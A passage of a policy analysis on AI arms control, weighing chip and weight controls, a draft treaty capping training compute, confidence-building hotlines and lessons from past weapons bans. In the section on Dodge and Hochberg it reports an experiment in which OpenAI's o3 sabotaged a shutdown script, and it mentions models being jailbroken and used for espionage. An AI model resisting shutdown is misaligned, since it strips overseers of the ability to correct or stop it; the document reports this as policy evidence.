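Success at one aim is little evidence of success at the others. Chip controls might delay China's best models by a year without affecting a terrorist who downloads published weights. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a virus may stop a terrorist, but it won't slow a government that trains its own models.

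Some proposals would both limit who holds the capabilities and regulate how they are used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the US export controls of October 2022 as the beginning of a de facto nonproliferation regime for the most advanced AI chips. It proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict nonmembers' access to these chips. A state could gain access by joining, and an international agency would provide assurances about how members use the chips. The prospect of access would give a rival a reason to cooperate, which controls aimed at one country do not.

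### The parallel with fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for nonproliferation to keep "rogue actors" away from AI that could help them kill on a large scale. It also calls for states to strengthen their own economies and armed forces, and to deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Making either requires a difficult industrial process that few organisations have mastered. More compute generally makes a model more capable, just as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. To support this comparison, they cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count, unlike algorithms.

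The comparison between chips and fissile material works better for training a model than for running one. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, but a model can be copied any number of times once it is trained, and each copy runs on far fewer chips than training required. Chip controls might therefore prevent a terrorist group from training an advanced model but not from running a stolen one. This is why the strategy also covers model weights and the models that companies offer to the public.

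### Compute security

Compute security is meant to track where advanced chips are and keep smugglers from supplying them to rogue actors. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory. They would also supervise the disposal of chips that owners declared broken or obsolete, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

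Features built into chips could make smuggling them less worthwhile. A chip can estimate its location from the time signals take to travel between it and several known points. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, could switch off important functions if the chip was in the wrong country or its authorisation had expired. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not to replace export controls.

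### Information security

Information security protects the weights and the research ideas behind them. Companies would give access to the weights only to employees who need it, and would watch for insiders who might leak them. Governments would share intelligence about hackers and change the law to allow more thorough background checks.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to have security that can withstand well-funded terrorists and employees who would publish model weights out of conviction. They do not expect companies to keep out the best intelligence services. They argue that protection against a superpower could take years and would drive away talent. At most US AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance.

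They think publicly releasing a dangerous model could be much worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because a release also gives terrorists access. States could therefore agree to ban releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist's abilities.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise suggests extending nonproliferation from chips to weights, algorithmic secrets and some training data. The closest precedent for controlling a category of software is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its list. The paper also warns that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, which would make the virologist threshold hard to apply. Passing an expert test shows that a model has reached the threshold, but a model that fails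 might still pass after more training or with better instructions.

### Safeguards in the models

Terrorists may not need to steal a model if they can use one as ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the measures against such misuse "AI security". Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check questions and answers. They can also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Developers would be presumed partly responsible if someone used their system to cause grave harm.

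Experts disagree about how well these safeguards work. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, find it relatively easy to make advanced models produce what their developers try to prevent. Both can be right if some companies protect their models more carefully than others, but a terrorist can choose the least protected model. Safeguards also depend on keeping a model's weights secure, because anyone who obtains the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

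### Why the levers are aimed at rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rivals can deter a superpower because it has a great deal to lose. Terrorists are less predictable, so it is safer to limit what they can do. Denying AI to a superpower would also be difficult because its spies are hard to keep out, and an open attempt to monopolise AI could provoke an attack.

The superpowers share an interest in keeping these capabilities from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted anyone else to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its AI chips if the United States starts treating its own like fissile material.

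The distinction between rogue actors and superpowers is less clear in practice. The paper cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of powers uniting against terrorists, but that treaty mainly restricts states. The paper would leave the most dangerous models to "responsible states", and someone would have to decide which states qualify. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally sends them to China. Stopping that shipment would keep chips from a rival, whatever else it achieved, so China would have grounds to suspect that the controls are not aimed only at terrorists.

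### A draft agreement that caps everyone

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop all states and companies from developing superintelligence until they can do so safely. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI will cause human extinction at about 10 percent, and argue that no government should accept such a risk.

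The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Its drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft also limits the size of unmonitored chip clusters, using Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip as the unit.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
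| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

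The cluster limit makes it hard to evade the training limit. In favourable conditions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. Few private individuals would therefore exceed the cluster limit.

Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft allows people to keep running such models, since nobody can recall published weights. The limit on further training is meant to keep the models from becoming much more capable.

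A fixed cap would lose its effect as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the cap effective.

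The United States and China would both have to join, and they would lead the agreement through an executive council on which each has a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership. Members could own and produce AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither the chips nor the equipment to make them.

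Scher and colleagues use the blinding laser protocol to explain why they consider a rule on use insufficient. The protocol does not stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or creating one by accident. A treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent accidental creation, because nobody knows at what point developers would lose control. They also argue that a single violation could be fatal, since one uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to end humanity. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

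They add a practical reason to act before training. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to monitor how people use it as well as what they train, which is much more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

This case for a universal cap depends heavily on the risk of losing control. Someone who considers that risk remote will find decades of restrictions hard to justify, although the drafters note that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as terrorist misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues take the risk seriously but reject a voluntary halt, because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspections, so much of the disagreement between the two groups is about whether inspections would work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

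### What governments asked for in September 2026

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for more control over frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The version of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the President of Finland published on 21 September listed 20 countries and remained open to others. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries the next day.

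The signatories want companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

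These thresholds concern what a model can do, so the signatories accept that a model can be a matter of international concern before anyone misuses it. But they do not propose to cap training, restrict chips or prohibit the release of weights. On weapons, they ask only that AI remain under human control and comply with international law. They also warn against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which would be hard to reconcile with denying some countries the capabilities.

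Support was weakest among the countries a cap would need most. Stanciuc noted that the United States and China had not signed the statement, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India. The Netherlands did sign, which matters for chip controls because the chip-equipment maker ASML is Dutch, but the statement does not commit the country to any such controls.

Britain, France and Japan joined a related declaration in Paris on 9 November, with six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and ways to shut models down. The developers acknowledged the risk that users will remove safeguards, but wanted to address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models. The declaration does not limit who may hold a model. These governments support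 more oversight of advanced AI, but neither text shows that they support capability controls.

### The cost to civilian users

Capability controls can take useful technology away from people who have nothing to do with weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that their draft leaves most current uses alone. Companies could keep running existing models, and the technical body could approve exceptions for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The parcel firm from the earlier example could almost certainly retrain its small vision model without needing permission.

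This answer does not cover benefits from better general-purpose models. A laboratory that hoped to use one for drug research would have to wait, possibly for decades, or make do with a specialised system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, but they think avoiding extinction justifies the loss.

Controls aimed only at terrorists have much smaller drawbacks. Chip sellers would have more paperwork, and some researchers would have to prove who they are. The main drawback would be the loss of open access to the most dangerous models, which would affect researchers who cannot afford to train their own.

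### Turning a temporary lead into a grievance

If China catches up in advanced chips, as Horowitz and Kahn expect, export controls might delay it by a few years and leave a capable rival that remembers the attempt to hold it back. Such a rival would have little reason to agree to limits later. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think a US project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke hostile countermeasures from China.

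Supporters can answer this objection more easily if they are not trying to deny a rival the capabilities. A policy aimed at terrorists would have China protect its own chips but leave it free to compete. The draft agreement goes further, since the United States would give up its lead and China would have an equal veto. Other states might still resent a system that two countries control. The drafters respond that the council could expand and that members would gain access to chips.

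The remaining argument for controls that do target a rival is that they gain time, which could help if governments used it to improve safeguards or negotiate a wider agreement. If they only used it to extend their lead, the rival's grievance would grow and the underlying danger would remain.

### Weapons that armies already have

Capability controls would do little about the autonomous weapons now in use, which can run small models on cheap modules. The draft's training cap and its limit on chip clusters would not stop an arms maker from producing such weapons. The draft would also let an army keep running existing software that recommends targets, even if it had to move its servers to a monitored facility.

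Hendrycks and colleagues do not try to prevent the spread of military drones. They consider mass production almost inevitable and urge states to secure their own supply. They suggest hotlines and other confidence-building measures to avoid accidental clashes. They also doubt that a human needs to approve every minor attack, as long as one approves attacks that could escalate a war.

They concentrate on general-purpose AI because they think it could cause harm on a larger scale. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, including weapons that nobody has yet imagined. If they are right, capping development could prevent weapons that nobody could name in a use rule in advance. This is a serious reason to control the most advanced models, but it rests on a forecast, and such controls would not protect a soldier or civilian whom a cheap drone might attack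 today.

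## Positions that reject the choice

Some analysts doubt that states should agree on either kind of limit. They may believe that any binding limit would hurt the countries that comply, or that governments can achieve nothing more ambitious than hotlines and notifications for now. States could also use both kinds of limit, with rules on use for the major powers and restrictions to keep the capabilities from terrorists and criminals.

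### The argument against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a country will need its own cutting-edge AI to be a great power, both economically and militarily. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. If they are right, a limit on AI would harm a country far more than a limit on one type of missile would.

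Some who reject the choice between regulating uses and controlling the spread of capabilities trace the rivalry between the United States and China to politics. They argue that the two countries want incompatible world orders, and that AI gives each of them more power to shape the outcome. An agreement on the technology would leave that conflict in place, so both governments would still want to evade the agreement.

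Dodge and Hochberg then claim that China would cheat. They argue that American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the United States and its allies enforce treaties by law, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China had to comply. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else.

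They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about but lacked the will to punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. They also argue that a state that cheats learns more about a restricted weapon than one that complies, because the cheater keeps working on it.

They also do not expect inspectors to catch violations. The same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein without any change that an inspector could count. They consider computing time, model weights and engineering talent equally unsuited to inspection, whereas supporters of capability controls think that officials can at least count chips.

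Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control but depend on capability controls. They want the United States to deny AI to its adversaries without asking for their consent. It would impose strict export controls on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, covering chips, cloud computing, software, chip designs and skilled staff. It would also develop its own AI as fast as possible and press its allies to adopt the same controls. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the key technologies has a "half-life" of five to ten years.

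Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence shows how easily chip controls can be evaded. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If computing is as hard to observe as Dodge and Hochberg say, the United States would also struggle to police its embargo. Their preference for an embargo over a treaty is still consistent in one respect, because an embargo that is partly evaded can slow a rival, while a treaty that only one side obeys may be worse for that side than no treaty.

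Their call for speed is harder to defend. They describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that it is important to control the spread of such models. They do not explain how the United States would keep control of its own models while developing them as fast as possible. (Anthropic's model Claude, they disclose, largely wrote the part of the essay that covers this experiment, verification and export controls.)

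### Restraint without trust

Rivals have limited their weapons without trusting each other. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union pursued arms control on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and biological weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also appear to have shown tacit restraint on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* describes how the two superpowers arranged to exchange information during a "dangerous and distrustful period".

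Supporters of talks with China make the same argument about AI. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to shared interest rather than trust, since both capitals saw that AI could cause unintended escalation. Writing from the Chinese side of that dialogue, Xiao (2026) wants practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

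This reply answers the claim that a hostile rival makes every agreement pointless, but not the claim about inspection. American satellites could check on Soviet missile launchers, but satellites cannot inspect software. The reply works best for a rule that both sides want to keep even when nobody is watching, such as human control of nuclear launch. That rule would not slow anyone's research, so Dodge and Hochberg's worry about China slowing its competitors does not apply to it.

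China's record gives them some support. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

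This reluctance fits badly with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. A government that expected to gain by signing and cheating would have little reason to refuse. If CFR is right, China is more likely to refuse any agreement that would limit its capabilities than to sign one and cheat.

### How Chinese officials describe the problem

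In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's Arms Control Department, told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that US conduct was the fundamental cause of the stalemate in arms control. He said Washington was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages" and pointed to its spending on nuclear forces, its planned Golden Dome missile defence and its repeated withdrawals from treaties, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026).

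The remarks reported by Xinhua, China's state news agency, were about nuclear weapons, but China's defence ministry has made a similar complaint about AI. Its spokesman Jiang Bin was responding to reports that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. He said that China opposes using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance" and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*).

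China addresses the development of AI as well as its use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that states must regulate AI's development to keep it from becoming "a runaway wild horse". Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control has a chapter on emerging fields that covers technology controls as well as AI. China thus treats restrictions on access to technology as a subject for arms control in their own right.

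These statements show what China wants other governments to accept, but they are weak evidence of what it would do under an agreement. The United States has indeed left several arms control treaties, but Sun's reported account omits China's own nuclear expansion. Perry World House names American concern about that expansion as one reason New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

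### What confidence-building measures offer

If neither government will accept binding limits, they can still try to avoid misunderstanding each other. Lonergan judges the dialogue and incident channel that they announced in September 2026 by whether they would help with this. The measures would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, so a government can join and still continue all its programmes. This makes such measures much easier to agree on than arms control.

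The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the governments signed no formal AI agreement at the summit.

Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, traces the models for these measures to the 1960s, when the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba led Washington and Moscow to look for ways to stop the next one from getting out of control. The two governments set up direct communication links and later nuclear risk reduction centres. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, they set rules for warships and aircraft that met at close quarters. The agreement did not require either navy to give up ships, but it helped captains understand the other side's manoeuvres.

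Ashford considers the measures a successful part of American strategy because they lowered tensions while hedging against the other side being aggressive. A government could adopt them without first deciding whether its rival was trustworthy. This makes the measures less vulnerable to Dodge and Hochberg's objection, since a state that only exchanges notifications has given up no weapons if the other side cheats. Lonergan cautions that the geopolitical setting and the technology are different now, so the Cold War is only a partial guide.

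Others warn against asking for more too soon. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises a suggestion that US-China dialogue should aim for modest constraints on both countries' AI, because this would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. In its view, even agreed red lines for cyber operations or autonomous escalation would be more than the next phase can deliver. CNAS (2026) expects that talks can at best keep AI from causing crises and help leaders stop a slide into war.

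The head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research also has doubts about a treaty, but he has floated a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. He would like the United States and China to discuss it, the South China Morning Post reports. A moratorium would go well beyond confidence-building because it would limit what states develop.

### How a channel for AI incidents might work

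Tianjiao Jiang's proposed hotline is meant for incidents involving automated exchanges between computer networks. If one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity without waiting for a human, the other country may mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. As AsiaOne explains, the first government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

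In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren want to build a standing institution around such calls. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on what counts as an AI incident, regularly exchange information about risks, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier dialogues that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

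Without a shared definition, the two sides could disagree about whether to report an incident. A collision between two ships is obvious, but a government may not notice for weeks that its AI agent has accidentally entered a foreign network and copied some files. At regular meetings, the two sides could agree in advance on how serious such an intrusion has to be before it must be reported.

Carla Freeman doubts that Chinese officials would answer the channel, and it would have limits even if they did. The calling government may not yet know why its system acted as it did, and the other side would learn little from hearing that the incident is "still under investigation." The caller could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the recipient would have to compare the message with its own evidence. The channel can therefore correct an honest misunderstanding but cannot prevent an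 intended attack.

Some Chinese and American experts want commitments as well as communication. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang recommends that China and the United States set up a crisis mechanism for emergencies involving unmanned equipment and space assets, and explore a ban on unmanned platforms carrying nuclear weapons. He also suggests that they promise not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command. The ban and the promise would both be rules on use, like Melanie Sisson's proposal on cyberattacks.

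### Why nuclear weapons may be the place to start

Nuclear diplomacy is in poor condition. New START has ended, and a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome document. Perry World House doubts that negotiators can adapt the old two-power model to three nuclear peers, and observes that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

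Perry World House nevertheless sees an opportunity in addressing AI and nuclear weapons together. Concern about AI has created momentum for international cooperation that nuclear diplomacy lacks, and nuclear risk reduction could benefit from it. Perry World House wants proposals that China could accept, since China is a leading AI power and may see more reason to join these talks than talks about its nuclear arsenal.

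The same governments also have reasons to hold back, since states like to keep their options open while they are still learning what a technology can do for them. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted by AsiaOne, sees human control of nuclear weapons as an important point of agreement between the United States and China, but she also sees signs that both are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. They may find it easy to agree on who makes the final decision but much harder to discuss the warning and planning software that informs it, because that would involve secrets.

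### Different limits for states and small groups

States could use both kinds of limit, each for the actors it suits. Major powers would agree on limits to how they use AI, and would work together to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and criminals.

This position is more a combination of existing arguments than any one author's programme. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to it, but they rely mainly on deterrence for relations between superpowers.

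James Fearon gives a reason to treat the two groups differently in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He doubts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outdo people across a wide range of tasks, would let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because nobody could rehearse such an attack in real conditions and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off networks. Even a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

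Fearon therefore expects the main threat to come from individuals and small groups that use AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to undermine societies from within. If he is right, the major powers can tolerate each other's AI and concentrate on regulating uses that might start a war by accident.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government might attack first because it wrongly feared that a rival's AI was about to make its own nuclear weapons useless. A rule on how AI is used would not calm that fear, since the rival would still have the AI.

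Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Outsiders could then tell it from civilian AI, which might make it easier to check whether states follow rules on its use. Companies might join to win government business and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. Small groups would still require separate controls, because a terrorist who retrains a downloaded model has no reason to add a watermark.

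### Whether controls on small groups can leave states alone

The controls differ a good deal in how much they would affect governments:

| Control aimed at small groups | Effect on a major power | Effect on other states |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and identity checks on public models | Small if it trains its own models | Their researchers need a foreign company's approval |
| Better protection of weights against theft | Small; its own developers must pay for security | Stealing a model becomes harder |
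| Ban on publishing the most dangerous weights | Its companies may no longer publish such models | They lose access unless a developer supplies them |
| Worldwide tracking of advanced chips | Rivals may learn how much computing power it has and where | They need licences and must accept checks |

Filters cannot easily distinguish criminals from intelligence officers. As Dodge and Hochberg recount, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. A filter that blocked criminals from doing this would also have blocked this group. China could respond by using its own models, so the filter would inconvenience it without denying it the capability.

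A ban on publishing weights would be a greater burden. Russia's military developers rely on open-weight models, so a broad ban aimed at terrorists would gradually leave the Russian army with outdated models. China would have to stop its companies from publishing models that, in Dodge and Hochberg's view, are meant to damage the business of their American competitors. Limiting the ban to models that match an expert virologist would reduce the conflict with military needs, since an army does not need such a model to recognise tanks.

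Chip tracking is the hardest measure to confine to small groups, because it also exposes smuggling to China. Each government could instead police its own territory and share only reports of theft or illegal sales, much as Russia kept its uranium when the United States helped to secure it. But each would then have to rely on the other's guards, and a group protected by a government could still obtain chips.

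States such as Iran and North Korea fit neither category, because they have armies and intelligence services but are not among the leading AI powers. If the major powers did not restrict their access to a dangerous model, one of these states could pass it to an armed group it supports. Denying them the model would mean controlling what governments may possess, and those governments would have the same reasons to resist as any other target of nonproliferation.

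## What past arms control shows about which limits last

Researchers who compared many arms control agreements found that limits on use and limits on capabilities have both sometimes lasted, but under conditions that military AI often does not meet. Supporters of rules on use often cite the ban on blinding lasers, and supporters of capability controls often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each choosing an example that suits their side.

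### Forty-four attempts at restraint

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's 2022 CNAS study built on two earlier comparisons of weapons agreements. Sean Watts proposed six criteria for judging whether a weapon resists regulation, including how new it is and how widely armies have deployed it. Rebecca Crootof proposed eight for outright bans, including which countries join. Both considered the weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important factor.

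CNAS reduces these lists to whether states want the limit and whether it can work. The first depends on how states weigh the weapon's military value against its horror. The second requires a clear rule that armies can follow in practice, a way for states to check each other's compliance, and as few necessary parties as possible.

The study counts an agreement as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. Its table of past attempts comes from Scharre's earlier research on autonomous weapons and has 44 entries, from ancient Hindu prohibitions on poisoned arrows to New START. The table has no stated rule for inclusion. Grouped by what each measure restricted, the entries look like this:

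| What the measure restricted | Entries | Outcome according to CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| All use of a weapon, or use against certain targets | 16 | 8 successful or largely so; 1 overtaken by technology but kept in spirit; 4 failed or short-lived; 3 unknown |
| How armies may use a permitted weapon | 3 | 2 failed, 1 mixed |
| Production or possession | 8 | 7 successful or generally so; 1 collapsed after the Cold War |
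| Testing or deployment | 8 | 7 successful or generally so; 1 collapsed after the Cold War |
| Numbers held | 3 | 1 successful, 1 short-lived, 1 collapsed |
| Spread to other states | 4 | 2 generally successful, 2 with some success |
| Other (a submarine ban that states never ratified, and Henry VIII's limits on civilian guns) | 2 | 1 failed, 1 short-lived |

Rules that let armies keep using a weapon under certain conditions have done worst. Three of the four failed bans in the first row also had exceptions. The medieval popes banned the crossbow only for use against Christians. The 1899 declaration on gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and the 1907 rule on bombing protected only "undefended" cities.

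Most of these measures resemble use rules for AI, because they did not restrict the underlying technology. Only the four measures against the spread of weapons resemble capability controls. None of those four failed outright, but the standard for success is lower for them than for the others. CNAS describes them as, at best, slowing a natural process of diffusion.

### Rules that armies could not follow in war

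Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give a warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War. But a surfaced submarine is vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, so captains who obeyed gave up their vessel's main advantage. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking ships without warning. States reaffirmed the rule in treaties in 1930 and 1936, but compliance collapsed again in the Second World War.

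Requiring an operator to approve each target could put armies in a similar position, because a drone that needs approval is useless once jamming cuts its radio link. Commanders would have to accept losing the use of their drones whenever this happened, often in the middle of a battle.

Restraint can also break down by accident. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing each other's cities, and for a while both attacked only military targets. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Software that misidentifies a target could start a similar escalation, particularly if the other side cannot tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

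The history of poison gas is more encouraging. Germany's first large gas attack, at Ypres in 1915, did not break the 1899 declaration because the chlorine came from canisters. The Geneva Protocol closed this gap in 1925 by covering all use of gas in war. Armies kept their stocks, but in the Second World War the main European powers did not use gas against one another. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas. Bashar al-Assad later used gas against Syrians who could not retaliate.

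The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons, as well as use them. CNAS suggests that restraint in earlier wars might have been easier if armies had not owned the forbidden weapons when fighting began. An army without gas needs time to make it before it can use it. A ban on possessing autonomous drones would add little delay if they differed from permitted drones only in their software.

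Gas is also evidence that states sometimes give up useful weapons. The threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and aim. Most states have still decided that this advantage is not worth the suffering gas causes and the risk of retaliation.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

States tried to regulate how landmines were used before they tried to ban them. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allowed mines near towns only if they were close to a military objective or if signs or fences warned civilians. Many armies ignored it, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

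The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block a stricter text. Campaigners and sympathetic governments therefore negotiated outside it, and 122 states signed a treaty in 1997 that bans antipersonnel mines completely. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. According to CNAS, states had by then destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines.

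The treaty is simply worded but has some complicated exceptions. Members promise never to use antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", but the definition leaves out mines for use against vehicles, including those with devices that kill anyone who tampers with them. The definition in the 2008 ban on cluster munitions also has exceptions. Australia made sure that it did not cover an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. A ban on autonomous weapons could also have a short, memorable prohibition and leave the compromises to the definition. That would make it easier for governments to sign, though armies would still have to apply the definition in war.

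In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five had been members for more than ten years, but they border Russia, which had used antipersonnel mines in Ukraine, and they feared an invasion. CNAS had anticipated this in 2022, when it wrote that many countries may have given up mines they were not using anyway, and that a military threat could change their view. Other members have remained, but the withdrawals show that the treaty is weakest where its members most need weapons.

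No comparable pressure has built up against the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind a person temporarily, so they lose little by obeying it. States also agreed to the ban before any army depended on the weapon.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would resemble the ban on blinding lasers as long as soldiers could do the same job with remotely piloted drones. Where jamming makes those drones unreliable, it would be more like the landmine ban, because it would take away a weapon that a threatened army believes it needs.

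### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine have nuclear weapons. The effort to stop their spread is arguably the most successful for any weapon, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason.

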